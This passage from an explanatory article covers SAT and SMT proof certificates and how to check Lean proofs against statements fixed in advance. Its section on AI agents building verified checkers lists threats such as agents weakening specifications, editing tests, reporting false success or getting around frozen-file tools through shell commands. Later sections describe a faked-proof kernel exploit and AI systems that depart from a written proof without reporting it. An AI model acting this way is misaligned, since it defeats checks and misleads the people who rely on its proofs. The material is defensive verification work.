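To establish this in general, the certificate specifies one literal of the new clause as the pivot, and the checker examines every current clause that contains the pivot's negation. For each one, it assumes that every literal of the new clause is false, along with every literal of the old clause except the negated pivot. Propagation must then reach a conflict. In the example, the pivot is a, and only clause 3 contains "not a". The checker assumes not a and not b, which makes clause 1 false, so the step passes. The LRAT line is `5 1 0 -3 1 0`, where `-3` identifies the clause under test and the `1` after it is the hint.

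The reason this works is a small repair argument:

1. Take an assignment that satisfies all the old clauses but not the new one. All literals of the new clause are false, including the pivot.
2. Change the value of the pivot variable so that the pivot becomes true. The new clause is now true.
3. Only an old clause that contains the negated pivot could have become false. The side condition guarantees that such a clause had another true literal before the change, and it still has it.

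A checker that skipped the side condition would accept a refutation of any formula, because a certificate could add a variable and then its negation. For example, the formula consisting of the single clause "not a" is satisfiable, but a certificate could add "a" and derive the empty clause. The checker also can't rely on the certificate to list all the clauses that need testing. The verified checker that Cruz-Filipe, Heule and colleagues wrote in Coq goes through the whole formula itself and requires a justification for every clause with the negated pivot.

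The validity of a RAT step therefore depends on the complete current list of clauses, whereas an ordinary step depends only on the clauses in its hints. Deleting a clause can even make a failing RAT step valid. If we count the unsatisfiable formulas as the theorems, RAT is an admissible rule (discussed in a later section). It adds no theorems, but it can make proofs much shorter.

### What certificates cost

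The best-known large certificate dates from 2016. Ronald Graham had offered $100 for settling whether one can divide the positive whole numbers into two parts so that neither contains a Pythagorean triple, three numbers with a² + b² = c². Heule, Kullmann and Marek (2016), in *Solving and Verifying the boolean Pythagorean Triples problem via Cube-and-Conquer*, proved that such a division exists for the numbers from 1 to 7,824 but not for those from 1 to 7,825. Their formula has one variable per number, which indicates the number's part, and two clauses per triple, which prevent all three numbers from being in the same part. After simplification, it has only 3,745 variables and 14,672 clauses.

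Heule and colleagues split the problem into a million cases, called cubes, and solved them in about 35,000 hours of processor time, which took two days on 800 cores. The DRAT proofs filled almost 200 terabytes, and checking them took about 16,000 hours. The proofs were still 14 terabytes when compressed, so they published a 68-gigabyte file of the case splits, from which anyone could regenerate the proofs with another 13,000 hours of computing. In August 2026 Szeider found that the link to that file no longer worked.

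The original check used drat-trim, which nobody had verified. Later in 2016, Cruz-Filipe, Marques-Silva and Schneider-Kamp regenerated the proofs and ran their verified checker on all million cases. Adding hints increased the proofs' total size from 175 to 389 terabytes. The check took 2,608 processor-days but never used more than 67 megabytes of memory. The GRIT format has no RAT steps, so this check did not cover the proof that the initial simplification of the formula was legitimate. The Coq checker for LRAT verified that proof in eight and a half minutes.

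Storing certificates used to be a bigger obstacle, but in 2026 Szeider's tool, lrat-catcher, checked them as the solver produced them, without saving them. It processed 174 terabytes for the empty-hexagon problem, where the theorem is that any 30 points in the plane, no three on a line, include the corners of a convex hexagon with no other point inside. Szeider estimated that checking added about a fifth to the processor time of solving, but anyone who wants to repeat the check must solve the problem again.

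lrat-catcher also turns the result into a Lean theorem, though not through the kernel alone. Replaying a certificate step by step as a proof term ran out of memory on a 63-megabyte file. The tool runs a verified checker as compiled code instead, and Lean records an axiom stating that the run succeeded. This puts Lean's compiler and runtime in the trusted base, and a judge who permits only Lean's three standard axioms can't accept the theorem. Szeider's largest completed case concerns colourings of the numbers from 1 to 312 in red and blue. Every such colouring contains three equally spaced red numbers or eighteen equally spaced blue ones, and 312 is the smallest number for which this holds. The certificates came to 25.9 terabytes and the theorem depends on 914,425 of these axioms, all resting on the same compiler.

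For the hexagon problem, Szeider does not claim a combined theorem. The version of the tool used there gave the incoming data the same name in every case, so the recorded axioms contradict one another. The repaired tool uses a separate name for each case.

Certificates in any format are exponentially large in the worst case unless the complexity classes NP and coNP are equal, as Czerner, Esparza and colleagues note in *A Resolution-Based Interactive Proof System for UNSAT* (2026).

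### Competitions and SMT solvers

Certificates are now routine for ordinary SAT solvers. The main track of the international SAT competition has required them since 2016, according to Fazekas, Pollitt and colleagues. For 2026, the competition's *Output Format* lists several pipelines with verified checkers, and each team selects one for its solver. Under the competition's *Mandatory participation requirements for SAT solvers*, the organisers disqualify a solver if that checker finds a proof incorrect.

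The rule covers only the Main track, which is for single-core solvers. Parallel solvers are harder to certify because many processes exchange clauses. SAtRes (2026), a research group in Karlsruhe, reports that its configuration with real-time proof checking did significantly worse in the 2026 Parallel track. That configuration also used a different underlying solver, so checking may not explain the whole gap. SAtRes' *FMCAD'26* (2026) announces the first formally verified implementation of such checking.

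Certificates are less developed for SMT (satisfiability modulo theories) solvers, which handle formulas about integers, data structures and the like, and which program verifiers rely on heavily. An SMT certificate has to justify more than propositional steps. It also has to justify facts such as that x > 0 and x < 0 can't both hold, and every rewriting the solver did before it started. RAT steps are not sound here, because the repair argument changes one variable and leaves the rest alone. That may be impossible when the variables stand for conditions like x > 0 and x < 0, since the first can't be made true while the second is true. Proof formats and checkers exist, but Philipp describes the checkers as unverified, or limited to part of what the solvers do. The rules of SMT-COMP (2026), the solvers' annual competition, list five tracks, none of them for proofs.

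### Verified checkers written by AI agents

Philipp's study, from November 2026, tried to close this gap with AI agents, mostly copies of Claude Opus 5.5. Philipp works at secunet, a German security company. The motivation was Verus, a tool that proves programs in the language Rust correct. Verus turns a program and its specification into queries for the SMT solver z3 and accepts the program if z3 answers "unsatisfiable" every time. An agent rewarded for passing Verus has a reason to exploit any bug in z3, so Philipp's design trusts neither the solvers nor the agents that build the checkers. The study lists nine threats:

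| Threat | Countermeasure |
|---|---|
| An agent weakens a specification | Reviewers approve it first, then a tool refuses edits |
| An agent hides an unproved assumption | A scanner compares all such assumptions with a declared list |
| An agent edits tests or reports false success | A separate agent reruns everything from a clean state |
| An agent exploits a bug in a checker | Two verified checkers for each format |
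| A checker prints the wrong verdict | The proof extends to the call that prints it, and a tool freezes the printing code |
| A solver gives a wrong answer | Only an answer with an accepted certificate counts |
| A certificate is damaged or malicious | A bad step can only make the check fail |
| Verus mistranslates a program | A validator recomputes the last translation stage for each query |
| Two trusted programs read the same text differently | Tests compare their readings |

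For each certificate format, agents first wrote a specification, a checker and a proof of the checker's soundness in Isabelle. Other agents then wrote a much faster checker in Rust and used Verus to verify it against a line-by-line copy of the Isabelle specification. The two checkers have separate code and were verified with different proof tools, but they are not fully independent, because the agents who wrote the second had read the Isabelle files. Nobody has proved that the copied specification matches the original. Queries about machine integers and floating-point numbers have only one checker.

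The agents also extended z3 to produce certificates. Philipp then ran Verus on 20 Rust packages, which generated 3,726 queries, and the checkers certified the answers to all of them. Both SMT checkers accepted 3,710, and the single checker for machine arithmetic accepted the other 16. Certification took about as long as Verus's own run. The packages included the three Rust checkers, so the proof of their correctness no longer depends on trusting z3. The other 17 packages were small examples from the project, so this result doesn't predict how well the method would work on other people's code.

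In answer-set programming, a rule-based language for search problems, both checkers accepted the proofs from 15,662 of 15,693 solver runs. The Rust checker for LRAT proofs was as fast as the fastest unverified checker with one thread, and took 38% of that time with eight threads.

The trusted base still includes Isabelle's kernel and code generator, several compilers, the part of Verus that translates Rust, the programs that read the input files, and the code that prints the verdict. It also includes the specifications, about 2,500 lines in Isabelle and about as many in the copies, which are the only part that a human reviewed. The agents wrote some 130,000 lines of Isabelle and Rust. Most of the agents used the same model, so a reviewing agent may miss the same errors as the agent it reviews.

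Philipp also planted faults to see which the system would catch. The verified checkers rejected every false certificate, but the ordinary tools around them had six gaps. One tool blocked agents from changing frozen specifications with an editing program, but they could still do so with shell commands. It now inspects those too. The scanner overlooked changes to the code that prints the verdict, so an altered checker could reject a proof and still print "verified". The scan now fails if anything in the files containing that code changes. These tools still run under the agents' own user account, so an agent determined to disable them could probably do it.

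Comparing existing software with the new checkers exposed soundness bugs in three older proof checkers and wrong "unsatisfiable" answers from several solvers, including z3. For example, the LRAT checker distributed with drat-trim did not check that the hints for an empty clause end in a conflict. Someone had already proposed a fix.

A new SMT solver called Sundance ignored the commands that withdraw an assumption, so it could refute a different problem from the one it was given. Its certificate was a valid refutation of that other problem, and Philipp's LRAT checker correctly accepted it. Checking the certificate's steps cannot catch this fault, so Philipp's SMT checkers read the original query directly and count an answer as certified only if every assumption in the refutation is still in force in that query.

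## Fixing the theorem statement and the permitted axioms first

A checker can correctly accept a proof of the wrong statement, as when the solver Sundance refuted a different problem from the one in its input. Someone who judges a mathematical proof can prevent this by writing the theorem statement in the formal language, reading every definition it depends on, and listing the permitted axioms before any proof arrives. Whoever writes the proof must then prove that statement using only those axioms.

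### Writing the statement

In Lean, the usual result of this work is a challenge file, which states the theorem and has the placeholder `sorry` where the proof would go. A very small one could contain this line:

`theorem add_comm (a b : Nat) : a + b = b + a := by sorry`

The author submits a separate file with a proof, and a tool compares its statement with the judge's (the next section describes how). Rute (2025), in *Standards for Lean proofs of unsolved problems*, proposed that the Lean community write the judge's statements for many open problems, so that everyone who claims a solution has the same target. Timothy Chow replied that this is much easier for a famous conjecture than for a lemma in a new preprint. Even when the author is honest and helpful, an ordinary referee would struggle to confirm that the formal lemma matches the written one.

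Definitions need the same protection as the theorem. Axiom Math's *verify_proof*, an online service that compares a proof with a statement fixed beforehand, also compares the definitions. If the judge's file defines `foo` as 5, the submitted file must do so too. The exception is when a problem asks for an answer, such as the value of a sum, and the judge has to leave its definition blank. The proof's author can then define the answer as "the value of that sum", which makes the proof correct but useless. The service doesn't check for this because nobody has a precise definition of a proper answer, so a person has to check what the author filled in.

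Stating Fermat's Last Theorem takes only whole numbers, powers and addition, all of which Mathlib supplies. Stating other famous results takes far more. On Xena, Buzzard describes a Lean statement of the Hodge conjecture, a problem in geometry, that relies on over 10,000 lines of code beyond Mathlib. The company Axiom announced a formal proof of the classification of finite simple groups, which lists all the building blocks of finite symmetry. The file with the statement imports over 250,000 lines of an AI-written library, and about 5,600 of those lines contain the definitions that determine what the theorem means. Buzzard had not met anyone who claimed to have carefully checked the definitions of the 26 exceptional groups.

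Buzzard thinks that by far the strongest evidence that Axiom's statement is right is that Axiom's code proves it. A proof is evidence against some errors. If one of the exceptional groups were defined wrongly, the real group would probably be missing from the list, and the theorem would then be false and have no proof. Buzzard's misstated version of Fermat's Last Theorem, which fails to exclude zero, would be caught in the same way. But a proof is no evidence against an error that makes the statement weaker, such as a definition so loose that the list covers groups it shouldn't. Such errors make a proof easier to find, and an AI system that searches for any acceptable proof is likely to benefit from them.

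Proving familiar facts about a definition is one way to test it. Joseph Myers, another participant in Rute's discussion, distinguished between having enough such facts to be confident that a definition means what it should and having enough to use it conveniently in serious proofs. A judge needs the first. In an earlier discussion, Rute (2025) suggested a program that would extract only the theorem's statement and the definitions it depends on from a long AI-written development, so that a person could read them.

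### Lean's three standard axioms

The Lean command `#print axioms`, followed by a theorem's name, lists every axiom the theorem depends on, directly or indirectly. Lean's reference manual calls three axioms standard and benign.

**`propext`** (propositional extensionality) states that two propositions are equal if each implies the other. For example, "n is even" and "n + 2 is even" are equal, so a proof may replace one with the other wherever it occurs.

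**`Quot.sound`** is an axiom about quotients, which are types that treat related objects as one. For example, Lean's kernel can form a type of hours on a 12-hour clock from the whole numbers, and `Quot.sound` makes the hour of 1 equal to the hour of 13. Lean also uses the axiom to prove that two functions are equal if they give the same output for every input.

**`Classical.choice`** takes a proof that a type has at least one element and returns an element of that type, without specifying which one. Combined with the other two axioms, it implies that every proposition is either true or false (the law of the excluded middle).

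Most mathematicians use all of these principles without comment. Some logicians avoid `Classical.choice`, because a proof that uses it can show that an object exists without giving a way to find it. A judge who cares about this can leave the axiom off the permitted list.

A judge should also specify the version of Lean, since the same file can produce different axiom lists in different versions. Artificial Wasteland's *The Footprint Moved*, a page on a website that AI models write, gives the example of a one-line theorem about even numbers. Lean 4.35.0 lists `propext` and `Quot.sound` for it, and Lean 4.36.0 adds `Classical.choice`. The proof relies on a routine fact that Lean looks up automatically, and the newer version finds a different proof of that fact. The theorem still means the same thing, but a judge who had excluded choice would now reject it. The page also warns that the axiom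 list at the end of `lake check`, the command that rechecks a whole project, covers everything the command exported, including Lean's own basic library. The list therefore included all three axioms even for a project whose only theorem used none.

### `sorry` and custom axioms

People write formal proofs in pieces and put `sorry` where a piece is missing. Lean gives a warning and fills the gap with an axiom called `sorryAx`, which supplies a proof of any statement. Lean also uses `sorryAx` when a proof contains an error. If `sorryAx` appears in a theorem's list of axioms, some proof the theorem depends on is unfinished, though it may be in a distant lemma. Lean's editor shows double check marks beside a proved theorem even when an earlier lemma uses `sorry`.

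Anyone can also declare a new axiom. Lean allows `axiom bad : 2 + 2 = 5`, and the kernel will accept every consequence of it. A proof that depends on a custom axiom shows only that the theorem is true if the axiom is. Such a proof can still be valuable. Rute could imagine a good one that takes one important earlier result as an axiom because formalising it would be too hard. But Rute estimated that every axiom "makes the proof twice as hard to trust". The judge has to read the axiom as carefully as the theorem, and if it contradicts the rest of mathematics, the theorem is worthless, because any statement can be proved from a contradiction (the principle of explosion).

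By default, Axiom Math's service permits only the three standard axioms. A judge can permit another by declaring it in the statement file and turning on an option. The author must then repeat the declaration exactly.

### Native evaluation

The kernel itself can prove 2 + 2 ≠ 5 by running the procedure `decide`, but it is too slow for large calculations. The variant `native_decide` compiles the procedure to machine code and runs that instead. As with Szeider's certificates, Lean records the result as an axiom that the kernel doesn't recheck, which adds the compiler to the trusted base.

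Native evaluation requires trust in replacement functions as well as the compiler. These are faster versions, often written in another language, that Lean's libraries attach to many functions. The kernel uses the original definition, while the compiled program runs the replacement. If the two disagree on even one input, a proof could get one value from the kernel and another from native evaluation, and derive a contradiction. Every replacement therefore has to match its original exactly, but the kernel doesn't check that it does.

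Lean's developers consider native evaluation generally trustworthy inside well-tested tactics, such as `bv_decide`, which proves facts about machine integers with the help of a SAT solver. These tactics add to the trusted code, but the added code is fixed and people have vetted it. Letting a proof's author use native evaluation freely is riskier. In July 2025 the company Harmonic announced proofs of problems from the International Mathematical Olympiad that relied on native evaluation. According to Niels Voss, who summarised the history in Rute's discussion, Kim Morrison checked the uses by hand and found them acceptable, though a bit scary. A separate kernel could not have replaced that review, because it has no access to Lean's compiler.

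Lean has changed how it reports native evaluation. In 2023 Mario Carneiro found that a proof could use native evaluation without the corresponding axiom appearing in the list. Voss thinks this led Lean's developers to add a general axiom called `Lean.trustCompiler`. Up to version 4.28, Lean listed that axiom or one of two related ones for a proof by native evaluation, however many calculations the proof contained. Since version 4.29, Lean has recorded a separate axiom for each calculation, whose name contains the theorem's name followed by `_native.native_decide`. This is why Szeider's theorem about coloured numbers depends on so many axioms.

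The new list is more informative, since each axiom states one specific result that someone could recompute. But a judge who searches it for `Lean.trustCompiler`, as older instructions recommend, will find nothing in a proof from a recent version. Permitting every axiom whose name fits the new pattern is also unsafe, as Axiom Math's documentation warns, because a dishonest author can give a false axiom a matching name. A judge can avoid both problems by rejecting every axiom that is not on a list of permitted ones.

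### Goldbach's conjecture with a weaker equals sign

A proof that uses only permitted axioms can still mislead if the judge takes the theorem statement from the proof's author. Karazoupis (2026), in *The Limits of Machine-Certified Mathematics in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, tested this in December with Goldbach's conjecture, which states that every even number greater than 2 is the sum of two primes. The experiment used a version which states that every even number from 6 upwards is the sum of two odd primes.

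Karazoupis kept the ordinary definition of a prime and Lean's ordinary arithmetic, and changed only the equation, from p + q = n to (p + q) − n = 0. The two equations are equivalent for integers. But Lean's natural numbers have no negative values, and a subtraction that would go below zero returns 0, so 6 − 20 is 0. The submitted statement therefore requires only that the two primes add up to n or less.

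The proof is then trivial, because it gives the primes 3 and 3 for every n. Their sum is 6, which is never more than n, so the difference is always zero. Karazoupis submitted the proof to Comparator Live, an online checking service, where all six kernels accepted it. It used no custom axioms and no `sorry`. A separate program then tested the two primes with exact integer arithmetic on 999,998 even targets. Their sum was wrong for every target except 6.

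The six kernels correctly accepted the proof, because the formal statement is true. Using six kernels guards against a bug in one of them, but they all check the proof against the same statement, so they can't correct that statement. Karazoupis built the example to mislead, and a reader who knows how Lean subtracts would see the trick in a few seconds, but it would be much harder to see if the subtraction were in one definition among thousands of lines. If the judge had written the statement with an equals sign, the comparison with the submitted file would have failed before anyone looked at the proof.

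Sonny, in *What “Lean-Verified” Means, and What It Does Not*, collected smaller examples of misleading Lean files. Lean builds all of these without an error:

| Apparent theorem | Why Lean accepts it | Axioms listed | What exposes it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 + 2 = 5 | a custom axiom states it | the custom axiom | the axiom list |
| 2 + 2 = 5 | the proof is `sorry` | `sorryAx` | the axiom list |
| 2 + 2 = 5 | the numbers belong to a type that contains only 0 | `propext` | reading the statement |
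| 2 + 2 = 5 | the file redefines the plus sign to add one extra | none | reading the definitions |
| 1 is prime | the definition of "prime" omits the condition n ≥ 2 | `propext` | reading the definitions |

An independent checker that allowed only the three standard axioms rejected the first two files and accepted the others. The file with the redefined plus sign has the shortest axiom list, so a short list doesn't show that a theorem statement means what it appears to mean.

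A theorem's statement can also depend on text outside it. Lean lets a file declare variables and assumptions once for all the theorems that follow. If those assumptions contradict each other, a theorem that depends on them holds only because its conditions can never be met. Rute mentions inconsistent variables placed before a theorem as one of the simple ways to make a proof look better than it is. You can see the problem only in the theorem's full form, with all assumptions written out.

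### When the screen shows a different statement

The kernel works with terms in Lean's core language, which few people read. People see a version that the proof assistant prints in ordinary notation, and this printed version can be wrong. Freek Wiedijk named this problem Pollack-inconsistency, after Randy Pollack, who had written about when to believe a machine-checked proof. Roughly, a system is Pollack-inconsistent if it can print something it has proved in a form that becomes a contradiction when entered back into the system.

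A proof assistant can display a false statement when its kernel has proved a true one. Suppose a system lets programs give variables any name, including names with spaces, and the kernel has proved that for every number y there is a number x with x ≠ y. If a program renames y to "x" followed by a space, the screen shows that for every x there is an x with x ≠ x. Wiedijk found that many proof assistants could not reliably read back their own printed output, and argued that a small change to the printing code would fix this.

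Sonny's plus sign is a related problem, although here Lean can correctly parse its own output. The file gives the familiar symbol a new meaning, and `2 + 2 = 5` has that meaning both when Lean parses it and when Lean prints it. A reader can use a Lean command to check which addition is in force, but only a reader who already suspects something would think to do so. Lean lets an author change how almost any piece of text is parsed.

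A challenge file deals with both problems if the judge controls everything it imports. Lean then translates the judge's text using the judge's notation. The comparison is between core terms, where the operation behind a plus sign has a definite name, so it no longer matters how the author's file would look on a screen.

### Buzzard's questions and OpenAI's 722 papers

People checking a proof cannot write its statement first if the two arrive together. In October 2026 OpenAI published several hundred papers, written by an unreleased model, that claim to solve open problems across mathematics. OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* said that the company was including Lean versions of "many of the proofs" and would add more, but gave no number. The repository's description, quoted in *OpenAI Math Collection* (2026), warned that some of the results without Lean versions "could have issues".

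Estimates of how many results have Lean versions differ, partly because people counted different things. Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026), in *On mass-produced math*, counted 372 problems four days after the release and found complete Lean certificates for 42% of them. In November, Buzzard counted 722 papers and found that around 45% had some Lean code, which is a weaker standard than a complete certificate. One problem often has several papers. In theoretical computer science, for example, 40 groups of results contain 73 papers. OpenAI may also have added files between the two counts.

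Buzzard proposed four questions for judging such a collection, or any other AI-written Lean code:

1. Does the Lean statement match the informal one?
2. Does the code compile?
3. Does the code prove the theorem as stated?
4. Does the code exploit a bug in Lean's official kernel?

Of the 290 theorems with Lean code in OpenAI's collection, about 38 already fail the first question because their code doesn't state the paper's main theorem. One paper claims to prove Lech's multiplicity conjecture, a problem in algebra that had been open since 1960. The main theorem in its Lean file is Corollary 5.4 of the paper, which Buzzard calls an impressive result, but it is not the conjecture. Buzzard adds that OpenAI never claimed otherwise, and suspects that the company published before some formalisations were complete.

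Answering the second question can require a powerful computer. Buzzard's computer ran out of memory on Anthropic's 13-million-line proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. Buzzard declined to vouch for the proof until Anthropic provided a machine with 96 processor cores and 500 gigabytes of memory, on which the proof compiled. The third question covers the axiom list and any trick that changes what the code proves. Answering the fourth requires checking the proof with other kernels.

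When Buzzard wrote in November, many of OpenAI's papers had not yet been checked against all four questions. He had no reason to expect failures, but stressed that the work had not been done. Leech and colleagues had found in October that nobody had confirmed that the formal statements matched the informal ones. By then, OpenAI had withdrawn three papers and repaired 14 others. The withdrawn papers had a sign error, and none of them came with Lean code. This is some evidence in favour of the formalised part, though three cases are too few to establish a difference in error rates.

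Artificial Wasteland applied the four questions to 26 of its own Lean files, and the results suggest where problems are most likely. Six kernels accepted every file. Two files no longer compiled with the newest Lean, and eight theorems listed an axiom that the site had said they didn't use. The first question produced the most corrections, to thirteen sentences on the site that claimed more than the files proved. Twenty other discrepancies remained. In most of them, a file proved something exact about its own definition, but the page described the real thing that the definition was supposed to represent. The readers were AI agents checking pages written by other instances of a model, so they may have missed some mismatches.

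AI agents can produce formal statements much faster than people can compare them with the originals. Google DeepMind's *Formal Papers*, a collection of AI-formalised research papers, carries a notice that Lean's kernel has accepted the proofs without `sorry`, but that people still need to verify that the formal statements match the original ones.

### The Navier–Stokes translation dispute

People can agree that a formal theorem is the right one and still disagree about what its proof establishes. In September 2026 OpenAI announced that solutions of the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe fluid flow, can develop infinite speeds in finite time under a smooth outside force. It published a paper and a Lean proof, and Hales includes the result among the theorems formalised this year. In October *Navier-Stokes lost in translation* (Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen, 2026) argued that the Lean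 proof does not follow the paper's proof, and so gives no assurance that the paper's proof is correct.

They begin with the polynomial p(x) = x³ − x² − x + 1, which is never negative for x ≥ −1. They gave ChatGPT a faulty proof of this fact, which factorises p(x) as (x − 1)(x + 1)² instead of (x − 1)²(x + 1), and asked for a Lean version. ChatGPT returned a valid Lean proof that used the correct factorisation. The theorem is true and Lean confirmed it, but the written proof is still wrong.

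An AI system that revises its Lean code until the kernel accepts it will tend to depart from the written argument, because the kernel checks only whether the code proves the statement. If the written argument has a gap, the system has to prove the statement another way, and nothing in the process makes it report the change.

The first discrepancy they found in OpenAI's work is in Lemma 8.6. The lemma concerns an equation Nφ = F, where F is a known smooth function of two periodic variables and N takes the derivative in a fixed direction. The written paper bounds the solution φ and its derivatives up to order m in terms of the derivatives of F up to order m + 4. The closest Lean theorem needs derivatives up to order m + 5. The difference arises as follows:

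1. Both proofs split F into waves with frequencies k. Solving the equation divides each wave by a number that can be as small as a constant times 1/(1 + |k|), which costs one derivative.
2. The proofs then have to add up the contributions of all frequencies. In two dimensions, the sum of 1/(1 + |k|)³ is finite, so the written proof spends three more derivatives, for a total of four.
3. The Lean proof uses a similar sum with the fourth power, so it spends four more, for a total of five.

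The Lean bound is therefore weaker than the printed one, but it was still strong enough to prove the main theorem in Lean.

The second discrepancy involves the method as well as the result. To show that two solutions are identical, both proofs bound a term that contains the pressure. The written paper cites a known theorem about operators called Riesz transforms, for functions whose size is measured in a particular way. The Lean proof instead uses an easier fact about the same operators and compensates by controlling an extra derivative, which introduces a quantity that the printed bound does not contain. As a result, neither bound can easily replace the other.

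Bastounis and colleagues say they make no claim about whether OpenAI's written proof is correct, and they accept that the Lean code shows the theorem is true. Their complaint would matter to a mathematician who wants to learn the argument from the paper or use the four-derivative bound in other work. For those purposes, they recommend that the paper go through the same peer review as any other.

They also argue on theoretical grounds that no program can translate mathematical prose faithfully in every case, because resolving its ambiguities can be harder than the halting problem (predicting whether a program will ever stop). Because that result concerns all possible texts, it doesn't show that a particular paper is hard to compare with its formal version. In their study, ChatGPT pointed out each of the two discrepancies within about three and a half minutes, although it had a specific lemma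 or bound to examine. They describe the manual checking as delicate and very time-consuming.

A judge who only wants to know whether the theorem is true can ignore the written proof. If the judge also needs an intermediate result, such as the bound in Lemma 8.6, they should state it as a separate theorem in the challenge file. The Lean proof would then have had to establish the bound with four derivatives to pass the check.

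## Running the check when the author of the proof may cheat

A judge who has fixed the statement and the permitted axioms still has to run somebody else's file, and how carefully to do so depends on the author. Lean's manual distinguishes honest proof attempts from malicious ones. In an honest attempt, the author is trying to write a valid proof. It may contain mistakes, and its tactics may have bugs, but it has no code that serves only to get around the system, such as the debugging option that turns off the kernel's check. In a malicious attempt, the author deliberately tries to mislead the reader, exploit a bug or compromise the computer. Lean's developers treat every unreviewed AI-written proof as malicious. This is a precaution, since a judge who hasn't read the code can't tell which kind it is.

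Lean's developers have made their advice stricter as AI-written proofs have spread. In an earlier edition of the manual, they reserved their strongest check for proof marketplaces and competitions with high rewards. By June 2026 they had added "unaligned AI" to the list. In the newest edition, they recommend the check whenever a proof might be malicious.

### What can happen during a build

When Lean builds a file, its elaborator runs the programs inside it, including tactics, which authors often write themselves. Lean does not limit what these metaprograms can do. They can read and write files or start other software, so building a stranger's proof is as risky as running a stranger's program. When Anthropic asked Buzzard to look at its proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, he put the 13 million lines in a sandbox before trying to compile them. He explained on Xena that AI-generated code could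 in theory delete all of a user's files.

A metaprogram can also corrupt the verdict. It can change how Lean reads the rest of the file, so that a line that looks exactly like the judge's theorem means something else. It can add a theorem to the environment, Lean's record of everything declared so far, without sending it to the kernel. Lean assumes that the kernel has checked everything in the environment, so later proofs can cite the bogus theorem. A metaprogram can also edit other files on the disk, including the one in which the judge wrote the statement.

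### Check marks, axiom lists and replay

The simplest check is to look in the editor for a double blue check mark beside the theorem. The mark means that Lean has elaborated the statement and the kernel has accepted a proof of it, based on the definitions, theorems and axioms in the file and its imports. Running Lean's build tool, `lake build`, and seeing no errors or warnings gives the same assurance. This check catches a `sorry` in the theorem itself, an unfinished proof and accidental bugs in tactics. It misses a `sorry` in an earlier lemma, and it relies on the honesty of everyone who wrote the imported libraries.

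Listing a theorem's axioms with `#print axioms` exposes any `sorry` or custom axiom that its proof relies on, directly or indirectly. But the command runs in the same session as the author's code, which may have altered the environment that the command reports on. A theorem that a metaprogram inserted without a kernel check needn't depend on any axiom, so the list can show no problem.

A replay catches inserted theorems. When Lean builds a file, it stores the result in a compiled `.olean` file. The tool `lean4checker` reads the declarations from that file and sends them to the kernel again, and its `--fresh` option includes the imports. The kernel then checks an inserted theorem for the first time and rejects it. Replaying also catches faults in Lean's bookkeeping, for example when it processes several proofs in parallel. Lean's developers recommend replaying as a routine automatic test.

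`lean4checker` has three weaknesses. It has no challenge file to compare with, so it can't detect whether the author changed the meaning of the statement. It also doesn't check that the `.olean` file is well formed. Finally, someone has to build the project before running it. If a determined attacker's code compromises the computer during the build, "no further meaningful checks are possible", according to Lean's manual.

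*SafeVerify*, a tool adapted from `lean4checker`, adds the missing comparison. It takes two compiled files, the judge's target and the submission, and replays both. Every declaration in the target must appear in the submission with the same name, kind and type. Definitions must also have the same content, unless the judge left them blank. SafeVerify rejects any submission that uses an axiom beyond the standard three. It doesn't replay the submission's imports. It also doesn't protect against code that modifies files during compilation, so its documentation suggests compiling in a sandbox.

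### A number that Lean could not have built

In January 2026, *SafeVerify-passing kernel soundness exploit* (Hanson, 2026) presented a Lean file that appeared to prove Fermat's Last Theorem in a few lines. Its axiom list contained only `propext`. Both `lean4checker` and SafeVerify accepted the file, but Comparator, the newer tool from Lean's developers, did not.

The trick exploited the built-in code that the kernel uses to compare natural numbers quickly. This code relies on every number in memory having come from Lean's ordinary operations. A metaprogram in the file created an object that no ordinary operation could produce and passed it to the kernel as a natural number. When the kernel compared this object with a normal number, the code gave contradictory answers, and any theorem follows from a contradiction.

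Replaying the proof didn't help, because an `.olean` file is close to a snapshot of the computer's memory, and Lean loads it by mapping its contents straight into memory. The malformed number therefore came back exactly as it was, and the kernel made the same mistake again. Comparator instead has a separate program write everything out as text. In text, a number is a row of digits, so the malformed object came out as an ordinary number. When the kernel checked the proof with that number, the comparisons were consistent and the proof failed.

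SafeVerify's developer, who goes by GasStationManager, published a fix within six hours. The trick relied on a definition that Lean labels `unsafe`. SafeVerify was supposed to reject all such definitions, but it checked for them after the replay, which skips them, so it found none. The fix moved the check before the replay.

Henrik Böving, who wrote Comparator, thought the problem was much wider and called the natural numbers "a red herring". An attacker could craft an `.olean` file whose pointers lead to the wrong places in memory, and no kernel can check every pointer it follows. The kernel also relies on stored fingerprints when it compares expressions, and Böving was almost willing to bet that someone could forge one. In Böving's view, Lean in daily use skips safeguards for speed because it assumes a well-meaning user, and Rocq's kernel probably has similar weaknesses. The only consistent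 defence is not to load `.olean` files from an untrusted author. GasStationManager agreed that Comparator's approach was safer but also considered the natural-number problem a kernel bug, because a kernel that handles numbers itself should do so robustly.

Vlad Tsyrklevich, another participant, doubted that anyone except AI companies needed to worry about faked proofs, and was more concerned that a proof's code could harm a reader's computer. To read a Lean proof properly, people open it in an editor, which runs its code, and few of them use a sandbox. The most obvious target for a faked proof at the time was TheoremMarketplace, a site that offers bounties for theorems and used SafeVerify. The site's developer replied that the bounties were in play money because the checks might not be robust.

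### How Comparator works

The Lean FRO, the organisation that develops Lean, built Comparator for a series of competitions in which language models write Lean proofs. The judge supplies a challenge file and a short configuration file, and the tool's documentation, *Comparator*, describes what happens next:

1. Comparator builds the challenge file and exports the result as text. It does this in a sandbox, although the developers think a trusted file doesn't need one.
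2. It builds the author's solution in a sandbox. This is where the author's metaprograms run. They can read files on the computer, but they can write only to the project's build folder and to the folder that represents the system's devices.
3. A separate program, `lean4export`, turns the compiled solution into text. It runs in a sandbox too, without permission to change the build folder.
4. Outside the sandbox, Comparator reads the text and constructs every expression afresh.
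5. It compares the two statements, along with every definition they depend on, directly or indirectly.
6. It searches the proofs for axioms that the judge did not permit.
7. It sends the whole solution to Lean's kernel, including the parts of Mathlib that it uses. The judge can also turn on nanoda, an independent checker.

The text in step 3 limits what an attacker can achieve. Suppose a malicious `.olean` file takes complete control of `lean4export`. If the exporter ran in the same process as the rest of Comparator, the attacker might make Comparator report success. Because the exporter is a separate program, it can only send text, and Comparator accepts that text only if it contains the right statement with a valid proof that uses only permitted axioms. For this reason, *Export format*, a guide for people who write Lean checkers, says the exporter "is not a trusted component".

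Step 5 requires the two statements to be identical as core terms, not just equal by computation, so it can reject an honest proof. Joseph Myers pointed out that if the solution has different imports, Lean may interpret the same text through a different chain of library facts, which gives an equal but not identical term.

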